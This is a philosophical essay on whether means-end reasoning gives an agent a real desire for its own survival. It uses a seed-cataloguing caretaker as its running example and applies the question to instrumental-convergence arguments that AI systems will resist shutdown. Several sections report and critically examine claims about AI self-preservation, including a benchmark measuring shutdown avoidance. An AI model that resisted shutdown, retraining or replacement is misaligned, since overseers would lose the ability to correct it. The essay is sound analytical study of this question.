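# Whether means-end reasoning creates a genuine desire for an agent's own survival

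## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Means-end reasoning is how an agent works out what would bring about something it wants. A person who wants to be in Leeds by noon, and finds that only the 8:15 train gets there in time, ends up wanting to catch the 8:15. The case is harder when the means is the agent's own survival. Almost any project goes better if the agent pursuing it is still around, so an agent that cares only about its project seems able to reason its way to wanting to stay alive. Whether it then has a real desire for its own survival, or something that merely resembles one, depends on what desires are and how one desire can come from another. The question belongs to the philosophy of mind and action, but it also matters in practice because writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the same reasoning to predict that machines will resist shutdown.

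Suppose a caretaker looks after a seed collection. The only thing she wants for its own sake is for the collection to be fully catalogued. She takes no pride in the work and would be just as satisfied if a stranger finished it. But only she can read the handwriting on the older packets, so she believes the catalogue probably won't be finished if she is gone. One morning she notices a crack in the ceiling above her desk, and she moves the desk. Did she want to survive?

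The example is deliberately artificial. Real people would move the desk anyway. David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, an eighteenth-century text that still shapes much of this subject, listed "the love of life" among the instincts nature plants in us. The caretaker lacks this instinct, so any desire she has to live must come from the catalogue. Machines may resemble her more than any human does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) observes in *The Superintelligent Will* that agents with human-like motives often value their survival for its own sake, but that an artificial agent need not.

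The caretaker also has only one goal. If an agent has several, its survival may serve one and harm another. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, raises this complication against arguments about AI, since an artificial agent might want both to finish its task and to respect what people prefer. The caretaker has no second goal that its survival could harm, so the example shows the inference in its simplest form.

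### Belief and desire

The ordinary explanation of what the caretaker did is that she wanted the catalogue finished and believed that moving the desk would help. Philosophers call this pattern of explanation belief-desire psychology, and most of them think that beliefs and desires play different roles. Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, explains the difference by "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to fit the world. If the caretaker believes that drawer nine is complete and finds it half empty, she has grounds to change her belief, whereas if she wants the drawer to be complete, she has grounds to fill it. Smith takes a motive to be a state of having a goal. Beliefs have the wrong direction of fit for that, so on this account no belief can be a motive.

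The claim that beliefs alone do not motivate is named after Hume. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, he called reason "cool and disengaged" and "no motive to action", since it only shows the way to what some appetite already seeks. Whether he held the modern doctrine is less clear, and *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'* argues that he has no place in the present-day disputes called Humean. Applied to the caretaker, the Humean claim means that her belief about what would happen without her cannot motivate her by itself. Someone who did not care about seeds could hold the same belief and sit under the crack all day. On this view, any pull towards survival the caretaker feels comes from her caring about the catalogue.

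Some philosophers reject the Humean claim and think that judging something good can move a person without any prior desire (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Desire*, 2009). The argument about survival does not depend on this dispute, since it starts from an agent that already has a desire.

### Final and derived desires

Hume illustrates how desires depend on one another with a man who is asked why he exercises. The man says he wants to keep his health. Asked why he wants health, he says that sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason, and Hume calls this "an ultimate end". The man might instead have said that he needs his health for his work, his work for money, and money for pleasure, but that chain ends too. Hume thinks every such chain must end, because one thing cannot be wanted for the sake of another forever, and something must be desirable on its own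 account.

Such a chain stops at a *final desire*, which is a desire for something for its own sake that no further desire explains. A *derived desire* is a desire for something because one wants something else and believes that the first helps to bring about the second. The man's desires for health and for exercise are derived. Many writers call final desires "intrinsic" and derived desires "instrumental". The caretaker's final desire is also an *impersonal goal*, because its content, that the collection be fully catalogued, does not mention her.

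This definition of a derived desire follows Cox's *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief* (2020), which finds it in Hume's exercise example. Because it mentions only what explains the desire, it leaves open whether the underlying desire and belief also at least partly make it up. Some writers include that claim in their definition of an instrumental desire, but it needs an argument. Cox's definition describes what the caretaker's desire to survive would be if she has one, but does not guarantee that she does.

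A desire can be both final and derived. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a father who wants his child to do well partly for the child's sake and partly because he would otherwise lose sleep. Most people's desire to live is presumably mixed in this way, which is one reason asking people about it is a poor way to isolate the derived part.

A thing can also serve a goal by being an instance of what is wanted, rather than a means to it. Suppose the caretaker's final desire were that conscientious people go on existing. That goal is impersonal too, but her survival would be an instance of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a desire for such an instance a "realizer" desire. In the original case, her survival is a cause of the finished catalogue but no part of it. If the finished cards could appear without her, she would have everything she wants.

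Derived desires should therefore be fragile. Hume held that willing the means is "only secondary" and rests on the supposition that the means will work. Once a person discovers that the supposition is false, the means "must become indifferent" to him. If the caretaker learns that a colleague can read the old handwriting, her interest in the ceiling ought to fade. Whether people's desires actually fade in this way is an empirical question.

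### What "I" adds

The caretaker's belief is about herself, and she thinks of herself *as* herself. The man's belief about exercise does not obviously need this feature. Perry (1979) shows why it matters in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap. When Perry finally realised that he was the shopper, he stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart.

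Perry had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He changed his behaviour because he came to believe "I am making a mess". The belief that John Perry was making a mess would explain his stopping only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again uses the word "I". The same problem arises with any other description. If he had believed that the only bearded philosopher in the store was making a mess, he would still have needed to believe that *he* was that philosopher. The point also applies to words such as "now". Perry describes a professor who knows that the department meeting starts at noon but sits in his office until he realises that it starts *now*.

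Perry called these "locating beliefs". Here, a *self-locating belief* is a belief about oneself as oneself, which one would naturally express with "I". Some philosophers have since denied that these beliefs are special. Perry (2022) maintains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* that some indexicals (words like "I" and "now", whose reference depends on who speaks and when) are essential in the sense he originally meant.

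In a seed-store version of the sugar trail, the caretaker reads in a staffing report that the catalogue will fail if the holder of post 14 comes to harm. She does not know her own post number. As she sees it, she has an excellent reason to protect that person, and she might write to the director about it while sitting under the crack. She moves the desk only when she thinks "I am the holder of post 14".

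### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the reasoning that seems to give the caretaker a desire to survive looks like this:

1. The agent has an impersonal goal.
2. The agent believes that its own survival promotes that goal: "If I go on existing, that is more likely."
3. Wanting passes from ends to means: an agent that wants an end, and believes that something promotes it, wants that thing as well.
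4. So the agent wants that it survive. In its own terms: that *I* survive.

If step 3 holds without exception, step 4 follows. Step 1 doesn't refer to the agent, and step 3 is a general claim about wanting. The "I" enters only with the belief in step 2, and step 3 then makes it part of what the agent wants.

The plainest reading of "promotes" in step 2 is "makes more likely". There are other readings, and Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the choice between them matters a good deal to arguments about AI. On the plain reading, an agent can believe that her survival promotes her end a lot or only a little. Suppose the caretaker gives the catalogue an 80% chance if she lives and a 10% chance if she dies. Her survival then adds 70 percentage points to the chance of the one thing she cares about. If she trains an apprentice and the second figure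 rises to 75%, her survival adds only five. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a rational person's derived desire is stronger when the desire behind it is stronger and when the means seems more useful. The caretaker's desire to live, if she has one, should therefore shrink as the apprentice learns.

Claims like step 3 are *transmission principles*, and philosophers have long believed some version of them. Hume wrote that when the prospect of pain or pleasure from an object makes us feel aversion or liking toward it, the emotion extends to the object's causes and effects, as reason and experience point them out. His wording leaves it unclear whether the original emotion extends to more things or a second emotion arises, and much of the later disagreement is about this question.

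It is also unclear whether step 3 states a norm or describes what agents actually come to want. Smith imagines a man who wants to buy a Picasso, believes that the painting in front of him is a Picasso, and has no desire to buy it. Smith judges the man irrational, in a fairly gross way. This judgment is about what the man *ought* to want, and it presupposes that he could fail to want it. If step 3 is a norm, it implies only that the caretaker ought to want to survive, or that she does want to if she is rational. Step 4 as written requires a claim about what agents actually come to want.

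### How the conclusion gets stated

The argument is now used mostly in predictions about AI. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom developed the idea into his instrumental convergence thesis, according to which some intermediate goals, including self-preservation, are useful for almost any final goal.

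Bostrom words the point about survival in three ways. His official thesis is that such instrumental values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". On self-preservation, he says that an agent with a goal that concerns the future has an "instrumental reason" to try to be around then. He adds that an agent may place no final value on surviving and still, in many circumstances, "care instrumentally to some degree" about it.

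These are three different claims. The first predicts behaviour, the second is about what the agent has reason to do, and the third ascribes an attitude. The caretaker has a reason to move her desk before she notices the crack, when she has no attitude to the matter. She might want to survive but do nothing about it because the only way out of the building is to set fire to the collection. And a machine might reliably avoid the off switch, as predicted, because its training rewarded that, without thinking about its future or caring about anything.

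Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge that takes willpower to resist. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, even though doing so is useful for almost any purpose. That seems right, but it leaves open whether people *want* to fill in their tax returns. He also allows that a highly intelligent system might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds clearly to beliefs and desires. The prediction about such a system's behaviour could still be true, but "care instrumentally" would be at best a figure of speech.

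Later authors use different terms. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow takes Bostrom to claim that a superintelligent agent will "likely instrumentally desire her own survival", but he tests which choices it would be rational for her to make. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) foresees AI systems acquiring a "self-preservation goal". *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) refers to "sub-goals or motives" that follow from assuming that a system behaves rationally with respect to some goal. Thorstad states the argument without mentioning desire. In his version, survival raises an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations, so such agents are likely to pursue self-preservation and therefore to avoid shutdown.

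The differences matter when someone asks whether the caretaker, or a machine like her, wants to live, but for many other purposes they do not. Sharadin ignores any distinction between goals, desires and ends and calls this a harmless stipulation, which it is in a paper about what agents have reason to do. Thorstad's version can be entirely correct without answering whether the caretaker wants to live.

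The four-step argument raises questions that its users have mostly not needed to answer. Does an agent that wants an end also want the means to it, and is this always so? If so, does the agent in step 4 want this particular body or program to continue, or does it want someone suitable to be there to do the work? And what kind of state is this wanting? Some philosophers hold that it is nothing beyond the goal and the belief together, and others that it is a further desire that these two cause. It might also be only a tendency to stay in existence, or a plan.

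The remaining question is whether any of this affects what an agent will do. Tests of AI systems often set the matter aside on purpose. *SurvAIval* (2026), for instance, counts an agent as preserving itself if it blocks, postpones or undoes its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. It records the agent's stated reason separately, because a model's stated reasoning may not match what drives its actions. This is a sensible way to measure a hazard, but an agent that wants to survive can get the same score as one with a bare tendency to keep running. Telling them apart would require a situation in which they act differently, such as the day after the catalogue is finished.

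## How wanting an end leads to wanting the means

Step 3 of the argument moves from the caretaker wanting the catalogue finished to the caretaker wanting to be alive. This step must be a claim about what agents in fact want. People can easily confuse it with claims about what agents ought to want or have reason to do, which are easier to defend.

### Three transmission principles

Stated separately, the principles are these:

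- *The regularity:* people who want an end, and believe that something promotes it, usually come to want that thing.
- *The requirement:* an agent that wants an end, believes that something promotes it, and does not want that thing is to that extent irrational.
- *The reasons principle:* if there is reason to bring about an end, there is reason to do what promotes it.

The regularity has exceptions, such as Smith's would-be buyer of a Picasso, so it supports only the conclusion that the caretaker probably wants to survive. Even that conclusion is weakly supported, because the evidence for the regularity comes from ordinary people, and the caretaker is not an ordinary person.

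The requirement has no exceptions of this kind, but step 4 follows from it only if the agent is rational in the relevant way. Omohundro and Bostrom in effect assume that the highly capable agents they write about are rational in this way.

Wanting an end may be more closely connected to wanting the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* mentions the suggestion that some tendency towards instrumental rationality is part of what a desire is. On this view, someone who felt no pull towards anything that would get the catalogue finished would not really want it finished. This seems plausible, but a person can have a tendency without it operating every time. The caretaker could order index cards, chase missing packets and work late, and still never connect the catalogue with her own survival.

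Step 3 therefore needs the regularity to hold without exception. The closest defensible claim is the requirement, combined with an assumption that the agent meets it. The reasons principle doesn't help, because there can be a reason to do something that nobody wants to do.

### Reasons that do not depend on wanting

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, defends a version of the reasons principle that makes this gap clear. According to his facilitative principle, when we have an undefeated reason to do something, we have reason to carry out any one, but only one, of the plans that would make it possible. In his example, Annabel cares only about her career and not at all about feeding her two-year-old. She still has a reason to feed the child, and therefore a reason to buy food. Equally, a would-be murderer does not acquire a reason to buy poison by making the killing his goal.

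If Raz is right and the seed catalogue is worth finishing, even a porter who has never thought about seeds has a reason to keep the caretaker alive. The caretaker's devotion to the catalogue would not create such a reason if the catalogue were worthless.

Raz admits that he finds the opposing view somewhat appealing, since a person who neglects the means to a worthless end seems irrational in the same way as a person who neglects the means to a worthy one. He accepts that our ends affect what it is rational for us to do, but he denies that instrumental rationality is a distinct type of rationality with its own source of authority.

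Critics have challenged the principle that reasons pass from worthwhile ends to means. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, describes a man who sets out to have an affair with a neighbour's wife although he knows he shouldn't. He still seems to be under some rational pressure to take the means. In a milder case, someone who could equally well go to the beach or the mountains, and picks the beach, would be irrational to do nothing about getting there. The principle does not explain either case.

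Some of the dispute was about what Raz had claimed. In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, his reply to critics, Raz says that Mark Schroeder misreads him as denying that there are instrumental reasons, when he denies only that adopting a goal provides one. He also says that David Sobel mistakes the facilitative principle for the much broader claim that reasons derive from values, when it covers only the reasons we have because we have other reasons.

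The example of the man with the affair matters more here than either misreading, because Bostrom's argument is meant to apply to machines with pointless goals, such as making paperclips. If such a goal gives nobody a reason to act, then any rational pressure on the machine to want its own survival has to come from the means-end requirement.

### Narrow and wide scope

Philosophers usually discuss the requirement for intentions and necessary means. Adapted to desires, it has two versions, which differ in how much "requires" governs:

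- *Narrow scope:* if you want E and believe that M promotes E, then rationality requires you to want M.
- *Wide scope:* rationality requires that, if you want E and believe that M promotes E, you want M.

On the narrow reading, the caretaker's goal and belief are enough to require her to want to survive. But on this reading, requirements arise too easily. In Way's example, a student intends to pass a class and believes that cheating is the only way to pass. The corresponding narrow principle for intentions implies that the student ought to cheat, which most people find hard to accept.

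The wide-scope version rules out only the combination of wanting the end, believing that the means promotes it, and not wanting the means. A caretaker violates it if she wants the catalogue finished, believes that it depends on her, and doesn't care whether she lives. She can stop violating it by coming to want to live, by losing interest in the catalogue, or by ceasing to believe that it depends on her.

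The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* notes that giving up the belief seems less rational than giving up the end or adopting the means. The caretaker believes, correctly, that nobody else can read the old handwriting. Talking herself out of this to feel easier about the ceiling would be self-deception, but she could give up the catalogue without deceiving herself.

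Way reports a further difficulty raised by Kieran Setiya. If someone cannot give up either the end or the belief, they can comply with the wide-scope requirement only by adopting the means, so the requirement seems to demand this after all. A machine whose designers had permanently fixed its goal would be in this position.

At a single moment, though, the choice of reading doesn't affect step 4. If the caretaker has the goal and the belief now, and meets the requirement now, she wants to survive on either reading. But on the wide-scope reading, she may then get rid of that desire by dropping the goal.

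### May a rational agent drop its goal?

Bostrom thinks that rational agents will tend to keep their present goals, because an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about. He therefore includes keeping one's goals in his list of convergent instrumental goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require this. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies on means-rationality alone, and the timing problem, they argue, is that there is no time at which an agent violates means-rationality by abandoning its goal. While the agent has the goal, it has not yet failed to achieve it, and by the time the goal goes unachieved, it is no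 longer the agent's goal.

An example from an online discussion of the paper shows where people disagree. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and the wall will stay unfinished. She doesn't press it. A critic says Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue and is passing up a necessary means to it.

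Southan and colleagues had considered this "delay objection". They agree that it is normally irrational to arrange now to lack the means one will need later, but make an exception "when the means in question is the goal itself". An agent that drops a goal no longer has it by the time the goal goes unmet. Southan adds in the discussion that preserving a goal is usually rational, and the claim is only that abandoning one isn't instrumentally irrational.

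The critic seems to be right about goals like the caretaker's. On Monday she wants the catalogue to be complete whether or not she still cares about it later. Judged by that desire, a pill that would make her lose interest on Tuesday is about as bad as the falling ceiling, and swallowing it for no reason looks like an ordinary failure to look after the means. The exception fits better with goals that depend on the desire lasting, such as wanting cake tomorrow if one still fancies it.

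The exception also does not excuse a caretaker who keeps her goal and ignores the ceiling, because her survival is a means to the goal, not the goal itself. But if Southan and colleagues are right, she could give up the catalogue at noon and sit under the crack at one without being means-irrational. That would weaken the prediction that a rational agent will *go on* wanting to survive, though it would not affect the claim that the agent wants to survive while it has the goal.

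### How strong the derived desire is

As Smith points out, the strength of a rational agent's derived desire depends partly on how confident the agent is that the means will lead to the end. This suggests multiplying that confidence by the strength of the final desire. Suppose the caretaker's desire for a finished catalogue has a strength of 10, and she now puts the chance of completion at 0.9 if she lives and 0.2 if she does not. Her derived desire to live would then have a strength of 10 × 0.9, or 9.

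That is too much. If the chance were 0.9 *without* her as well, the same multiplication would still give 9, although her survival would make no difference to the catalogue. The second factor should therefore be the difference that the means makes:

derived strength = strength of the final desire × (chance of the end with the means − chance of the end without it)

For the caretaker, this is 10 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 7. The units are arbitrary, so the 7 is meaningful only in comparison with her other desires on the same scale. The formula is also risk-neutral, which a rational person perhaps need not be.

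The phrase "without the means" raises a difficulty that *Ends to Means* (Bedke, 2017) works through in detail. The paper is about how much of the weight of reasons for action passes from ends to means, so applying its results to desires is an analogy, though a fairly natural one. Bedke holds that an action is a means if it makes the end more probable, but this requires specifying the alternative that the action is compared with.

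Suppose the ceiling is certain to fall this afternoon. The caretaker can move her desk, stay where she is in a hard hat that gives her an even chance of living, or just stay where she is. The chances of a finished catalogue are then 0.9, 0.55 and 0.2. What each action is worth depends on the baseline:

| Action | Chance of completion | Weight against the average of the alternatives | Weight against the worst action | Weight against zero |
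|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the desk | 0.9 | 5.25 | 7 | 9 |
| Wear the hard hat | 0.55 | 0 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Stay put | 0.2 | none (−5.25) | 0 | 2 |

Wearing the hard hat is not a means if we compare it with the average of the alternatives. It would become one if the desk were a little harder to move, which is odd, since the hat would protect her no better than before. Bedke objects that this baseline gives too much influence to the best option. Using her chance of success before she acts as the baseline has a similar fault. If she is almost sure to move the desk, that chance is already close to 0.9, and wearing the hat would lower it. With a baseline of zero, even sitting under a collapsing ceiling counts as a means to finishing the catalogue.

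Bedke therefore measures each action against the worst one available. He says he is conflicted about this, because the result depends on which actions are included. If the caretaker could also burn the collection, the worst chance would fall to zero, and staying put would count as a means again. But moving the desk would still beat staying put by 7, so she would make the same choice. For survival, the natural comparison is between her living and her dying, which also gives 7.

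Another of Bedke's examples bears on impersonal goals. Someone has fired one interceptor at an incoming warhead, with a 0.5 chance of stopping it. A second interceptor would raise the chance that the warhead is stopped to 0.75, while an electromagnetic pulse would raise it only to 0.7. But the pulse has a 0.4 chance of being what stops the warhead, and the second interceptor has only a 0.25 chance, because it matters only if the first one misses. Bedke thinks there is more reason to fire the second interceptor, and anyone who just wants the warhead stopped should agree. Likewise, the caretaker's desire to live should depend on how much difference her survival makes to the catalogue, not on her chance of being the person who finishes it.

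### Hard cases for the principle

**A repugnant means.** The caretaker has only one goal, so nothing strikes her as repugnant. In this version, she also has a second final desire, with a strength of 50, not to put anyone in danger. Her desk is now bolted to the floor, and leaving it unattended would ruin the day's packets. The only way she can avoid the plaster and keep the desk attended is to have the porter sit there instead. If this makes the same difference to the catalogue as before, the formula assigns a strength of 7 to putting the porter in her chair. Does she want to do that?

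One answer is that she does want to put the porter in her chair, to some degree, but has a much stronger desire not to. To want something to some degree is to have a desire that counts in its favour. To want it all things considered is to want it more than the alternatives. It is rational to want incompatible things to some degree, as in Way's example of someone who wants to finish a paper tonight and also to see a film on its last showing. On this answer, "she wants to put the porter in her chair" sounds wrong only because we usually say "wants" of desires that have some chance of outweighing the others.

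The other answer is that a decent person feels no pull towards it at all, so transmission fails. This is hard to settle by introspection, because a pull of 7 might be impossible to notice against a push of 50. But step 3 as written allows no exceptions, so anyone who relies on it has to give the first answer and conclude only that the caretaker wants to survive *to some degree*. Predicting that she will move the desk also requires assuming that nothing she wants more stands in the way.

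An end can have several means, any one of which is enough. Suppose the caretaker's desk would be equally safe by the window or in the hall. If we compare each move with the next best option, her desire for each has a strength of zero, so she wants neither, although getting out from under the crack matters a good deal to her. If we compare each with leaving the desk where it is, each desire has a strength of 7, but she does not want to move the desk to both places. Raz gives a similar example, in which someone choosing between two equally good films has a reason to buy a ticket for either, no reason to buy both, and, having bought one, a better reason to see that film. Rippon, in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, builds a matching qualification into the requirement, so that nobody has to take one sufficient means if they take another equally good one. The caretaker can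 therefore want each move to some degree but, all things considered, want to make only one. Her survival may also be one of several ways to get the catalogue finished, if someone else could take over.

The caretaker knows that moving the desk will scratch the floor, but the scratches are a side effect, and it would be strange to say that she wants them. Yet if the floor gets scratched only when she moves the desk, the chance of a finished catalogue is 0.9 given scratches and 0.2 given none, and carelessly applying the formula gives a desire for the scratches a strength of 7.

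Bedke avoids this result by requiring that a means *make* the end more probable. He is responding to Niko Kolodny's case of a boxer who gives himself away with a "tell" before every punch. The boxer is more likely to land a punch if he has just shown the tell, but the tell does not help him land it. The "chances" in the formula must therefore be chances that the means brings about, not mere correlations.

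An agent's own survival can be a side effect too. Suppose a colleague can read the old handwriting, so the work doesn't depend on the caretaker, and the caretaker moves the desk only because the plaster would bury the packets on it. She expects to live as a result. But wanting the catalogue finished gives her no desire to live, and anyone who inferred one from her moving the desk would be mistaken.

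People sometimes want things they know are only signs. In *On Giving Yourself a Sign*, Dealy (2024) describes Tom, who has texted his crush Judy to ask if she likes him and badly wants the reply to be "Yes". The reply would not make Judy like him, but he wants it as a sign that she does. Following Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley, Dealy calls this a "signatory" desire. He argues that it is not just a desire to know, because Tom could still hope there was a "Yes" among his messages even if hackers had encrypted them so that he could never read them.

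Survival could be a sign of this sort. Suppose a fortune-teller whom the caretaker trusts tells her that she will reach ninety if and only if somebody finishes the catalogue. She might then want to reach ninety even after handing over the work. Dealy argues that if a person can produce a sign herself without spoiling its significance, wanting the sign gives her a reason to produce it, though an inferior one that reasons based on final desires can override. So perhaps the caretaker has a reason to take up jogging to help her reach ninety. Decision theorists disagree about such cases. Evidential theorists judge an act by how likely good outcomes are given that one performs it, while causal theorists judge it by what it would bring about. In any case, a desire for a sign is not a derived desire as defined earlier, because a derived desire requires a belief that the thing desired helps to bring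 about the end.

Dealy makes another distinction that matters for step 4, between "working" desires, which have effects in a person's psychology, and "idle" desires, which don't. He wants a new car. He thinks it is also true that he wants a new car *and* an even number of hairs on his head, since getting both would mean getting the car. But he never daydreams about the combination, and an odd number of hairs would not disappoint him, so this second desire is idle. If transmission yields only idle desires, then "the caretaker wants to survive" could be true even if no mental state with that content ever makes her look up at the ceiling.

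### Valuable to have and rational to pursue

Even an agent with a working desire to survive may not act to protect itself. Gallow distinguishes two claims that Bostrom's thesis conflates: that something would be instrumentally valuable to *have*, and that it would be instrumentally rational to *pursue*. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one because it would take time and he would probably fail. He thinks people who discuss what an AI system "will be incentivised" to do tend to slip from the claim about value, which is easy to establish, to the claim about pursuit, which is the one that predicts behaviour.

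Suppose the caretaker falls ill, and an operation would save her life but use up the money for the catalogue. The chance that the catalogue is completed is 0.15 if she has the operation and 0.2 if she dies and leaves the money. Survival at no cost would be worth 7 to her, but at the cost of the operation it is worth slightly less than nothing, so she should refuse.

Gallow then asks how often pursuing survival would be rational for Sia, an agent whose desires we know nothing about. A function D represents her desires by giving each possible world W a number, which is higher the better W satisfies them. Sampling her desires "randomly" means that three conditions hold: the expected value of D is the same for every world, values above that average are as likely as values equally far below it, and the values for different worlds are probabilistically independent.

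Now let A be an act that keeps Sia running and B one that shuts her down. She prefers A if its expected utility is higher, which is to say if this sum is positive:

Σ D(W) × [P(W if A) − P(W if B)]

Each set of probabilities adds up to one, so the differences in the brackets add up to zero and the common average of D drops out. The remainder is as likely to be positive as negative, so Sia is exactly as likely to prefer shutdown as survival. The same is true, in any decision, of any two acts whose expected consequences differ.

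With three or more options, Sia can be more likely to choose some than others. If the values of D also follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every world, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities, which is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and 0.5 for one that spreads its probability evenly over four worlds. Acts with higher scores tend to have more extreme expected utilities, good or bad, and so are more often the best option. This is not a bias towards survival, because if Sia is a novel and disruptive agent, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her life.

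For sequences of decisions, Gallow does find two biases. One is towards preserving one's desires, which is hard to reconcile with the timing problem. The other is towards acts that leave more choices for later. A dead agent has no choices to make, so this second bias may sometimes favour staying alive, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a general bias towards survival. Sharadin (2024) is sceptical on other grounds, arguing that neither probability-raising accounts of promotion nor their "fit-based" rivals support the frightening conclusions people draw from instrumental convergence.

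Gallow's result challenges step 2 as a claim about agents in general. It doesn't affect step 3 or the case of the caretaker, whose survival promotes her goal by stipulation. It also depends heavily on the third sampling condition. The caretaker is equally satisfied by every world in which the catalogue is complete, whether or not it is raining in Leeds. Under random sampling, the value of the rainy world is independent of the value of the dry one, so goals as simple as hers almost never occur. Gallow acknowledges that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to perform it, but sets this aside to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms. However, people build machines to do jobs, not to have desires drawn at random from all possible ones, and many jobs, like cataloguing seeds, take a while to finish.

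## Whose survival is wanted, and under what description

The formula in the last section gave the caretaker's desire to live a strength of 7, but it doesn't specify what the desire is for. Survival isn't something she does, so it may not be a means in the ordinary sense. And "she wants to survive" could mean that she wants herself to live, that she wants this particular woman to live, or that she just wants somebody competent at the desk.

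### Survival as a condition of acting

Bedke defines means as actions. Moving the desk is a means to a finished catalogue because the caretaker can decide to move it. She can't decide to survive in the same way, since survival is a condition she has to be in to do anything at all, so it isn't a means on Bedke's definition.

This would block step 3 only if actions were the only things we could want as means, and they clearly aren't. A farmer who wants a good harvest wants rain, and Hume's man wants health, neither of which is an action. In *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality* (2004), Smith and Harcourt debate what is wrong with wanting an end but not the means. Smith remarks that only some of our means-end beliefs concern possible actions. He concludes that instrumental rationality is about coherence between desires and means-end beliefs, and that its connection with intention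 is less direct. On this view, the caretaker's belief about her survival matters as much as her belief about the desk.

Survival may still seem different from rain, because rain helps wheat grow, whereas being alive only makes it possible for the caretaker to read the seed packets. Survival is in this respect an *enabling condition*, like the oxygen in the seed store. It sounds odd to ask whether she wants there to be oxygen, but probably only because nobody has suggested that there might not be. If gas were leaking into the room, she would open a window, and we would explain this just as we explain her moving the desk. She also believes that the catalogue is much more likely to get finished with oxygen than without it, which is all that step 3 requires.

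An agent who wants an end therefore does come to want its enabling conditions when she believes that they make a difference. When there is a leak or a crack in the ceiling, the caretaker's desire to survive guides what she does. On an ordinary morning, that desire may be idle in Dealy's sense, and she plans next month's drawers on the assumption that she will be there.

Survival helps an agent reach a goal only if the agent can still work toward it. If the caretaker learned that she was about to go blind, her survival would no longer help the catalogue, and her derived desire to live should disappear even though her life was not in danger. Strictly, she wants to stay alive *and able to do the work*. She wants to survive only because she expects that she will still be able to work if she does.

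Harcourt objects to Smith's explanation of why it is incoherent to want an end but not a necessary means. He thinks it falsely assumes that a person who wants something also wants every property she knows it to have. For example, the caretaker knows that most of the cards in a finished catalogue would be in her handwriting, but she doesn't care about that. If her survival were merely a feature of the outcome, like the handwriting, she would not have to want it either. But she believes her survival helps *bring about* the catalogue, and step 3 is about beliefs of that kind. Harcourt leaves open whether wanting the end without the means is irrational for some other reason.

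He does argue for one kind of exception, where a person wants something she knows is impossible for her. Suppose the caretaker has a month to live, the catalogue needs another year, and nobody else could ever finish it. She might still want it finished without wanting the other eleven months, and if Harcourt is right, this need not be irrational. The case for a derived desire is stronger when survival is in doubt but still possible, as when she notices the crack.

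### Where the first person comes in

Written out in full, the caretaker's reasoning includes some beliefs that the four-step version left out:

1. *Final desire:* that the catalogue be complete.
2. *Belief:* this is more likely if someone who can read the old handwriting keeps working on it.
3. *Belief:* **I** am the only person who can read it, and I will keep working on it if I live.
4. *Belief, from 2 and 3:* the catalogue is more likely to be complete if I go on existing.
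5. *Transmission principle:* an agent that wants one thing, and believes that a second thing makes it more likely, wants the second thing.
6. *Derived desire:* that I go on existing.

As in the four-step version, the "I" comes in with a belief, here the one in line 3. If we keep the goal and the principle but change line 3 so that the caretaker believes only a colleague can read the handwriting, she ends up wanting the colleague to go on existing, and she ought to inspect the colleague's ceiling. Her derived desire is about herself only because she happens to have the skill.

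People's ordinary concern for themselves doesn't seem to work like this. Perry (1976), in *The Importance of Being Identical*, imagines hearing that someone will be run over by a truck tomorrow. You feel pity, but when you find out that you are the victim, "a whole new set of emotions" takes over. When the caretaker learns that she is the one under the crack, she learns which desk to move, much as Perry learned in the supermarket whose sack to straighten, but she doesn't have to feel anything new.

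This assumes that the goal in line 1 is free of "I". The philosopher David Lewis had a theory on which no desire is. According to Nolan's *Selfless Desires* (2005), Lewis represents the content of a desire as a set of possible individuals, the ones the person would like to be. Wanting to have red hair is wanting to be one of the red-haired individuals, and wanting it to be warm is wanting to be one of the individuals who live in a warm world. On this theory, the caretaker's goal is to be someone in whose world the catalogue is complete.

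Nolan objects that many of our desires also rank worlds in which we never exist. He would much rather his parents had lived happily without children than been kidnapped and tortured to death six months before he would have been conceived. Lewis's theory can't represent this preference, because neither world contains anyone for Nolan to be. Lewis compared a saintly crusader, who would like to live in a world without avoidable misery, to a snob who would like to live in a better part of town. Nolan thinks this misdescribes the crusader, because wanting there to be no avoidable misery is different from wanting not to be in a world that contains it. He calls the second desire "cosmic squeamishness".

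If Nolan is right, the caretaker can have a goal that isn't about her. She can prefer a finished catalogue to an unfinished one even when comparing two worlds in which she was never born. This preference seems coherent, and most people have some like it. Nolan's other examples include wanting the Axis to have lost the Second World War, even if this had meant never being born.

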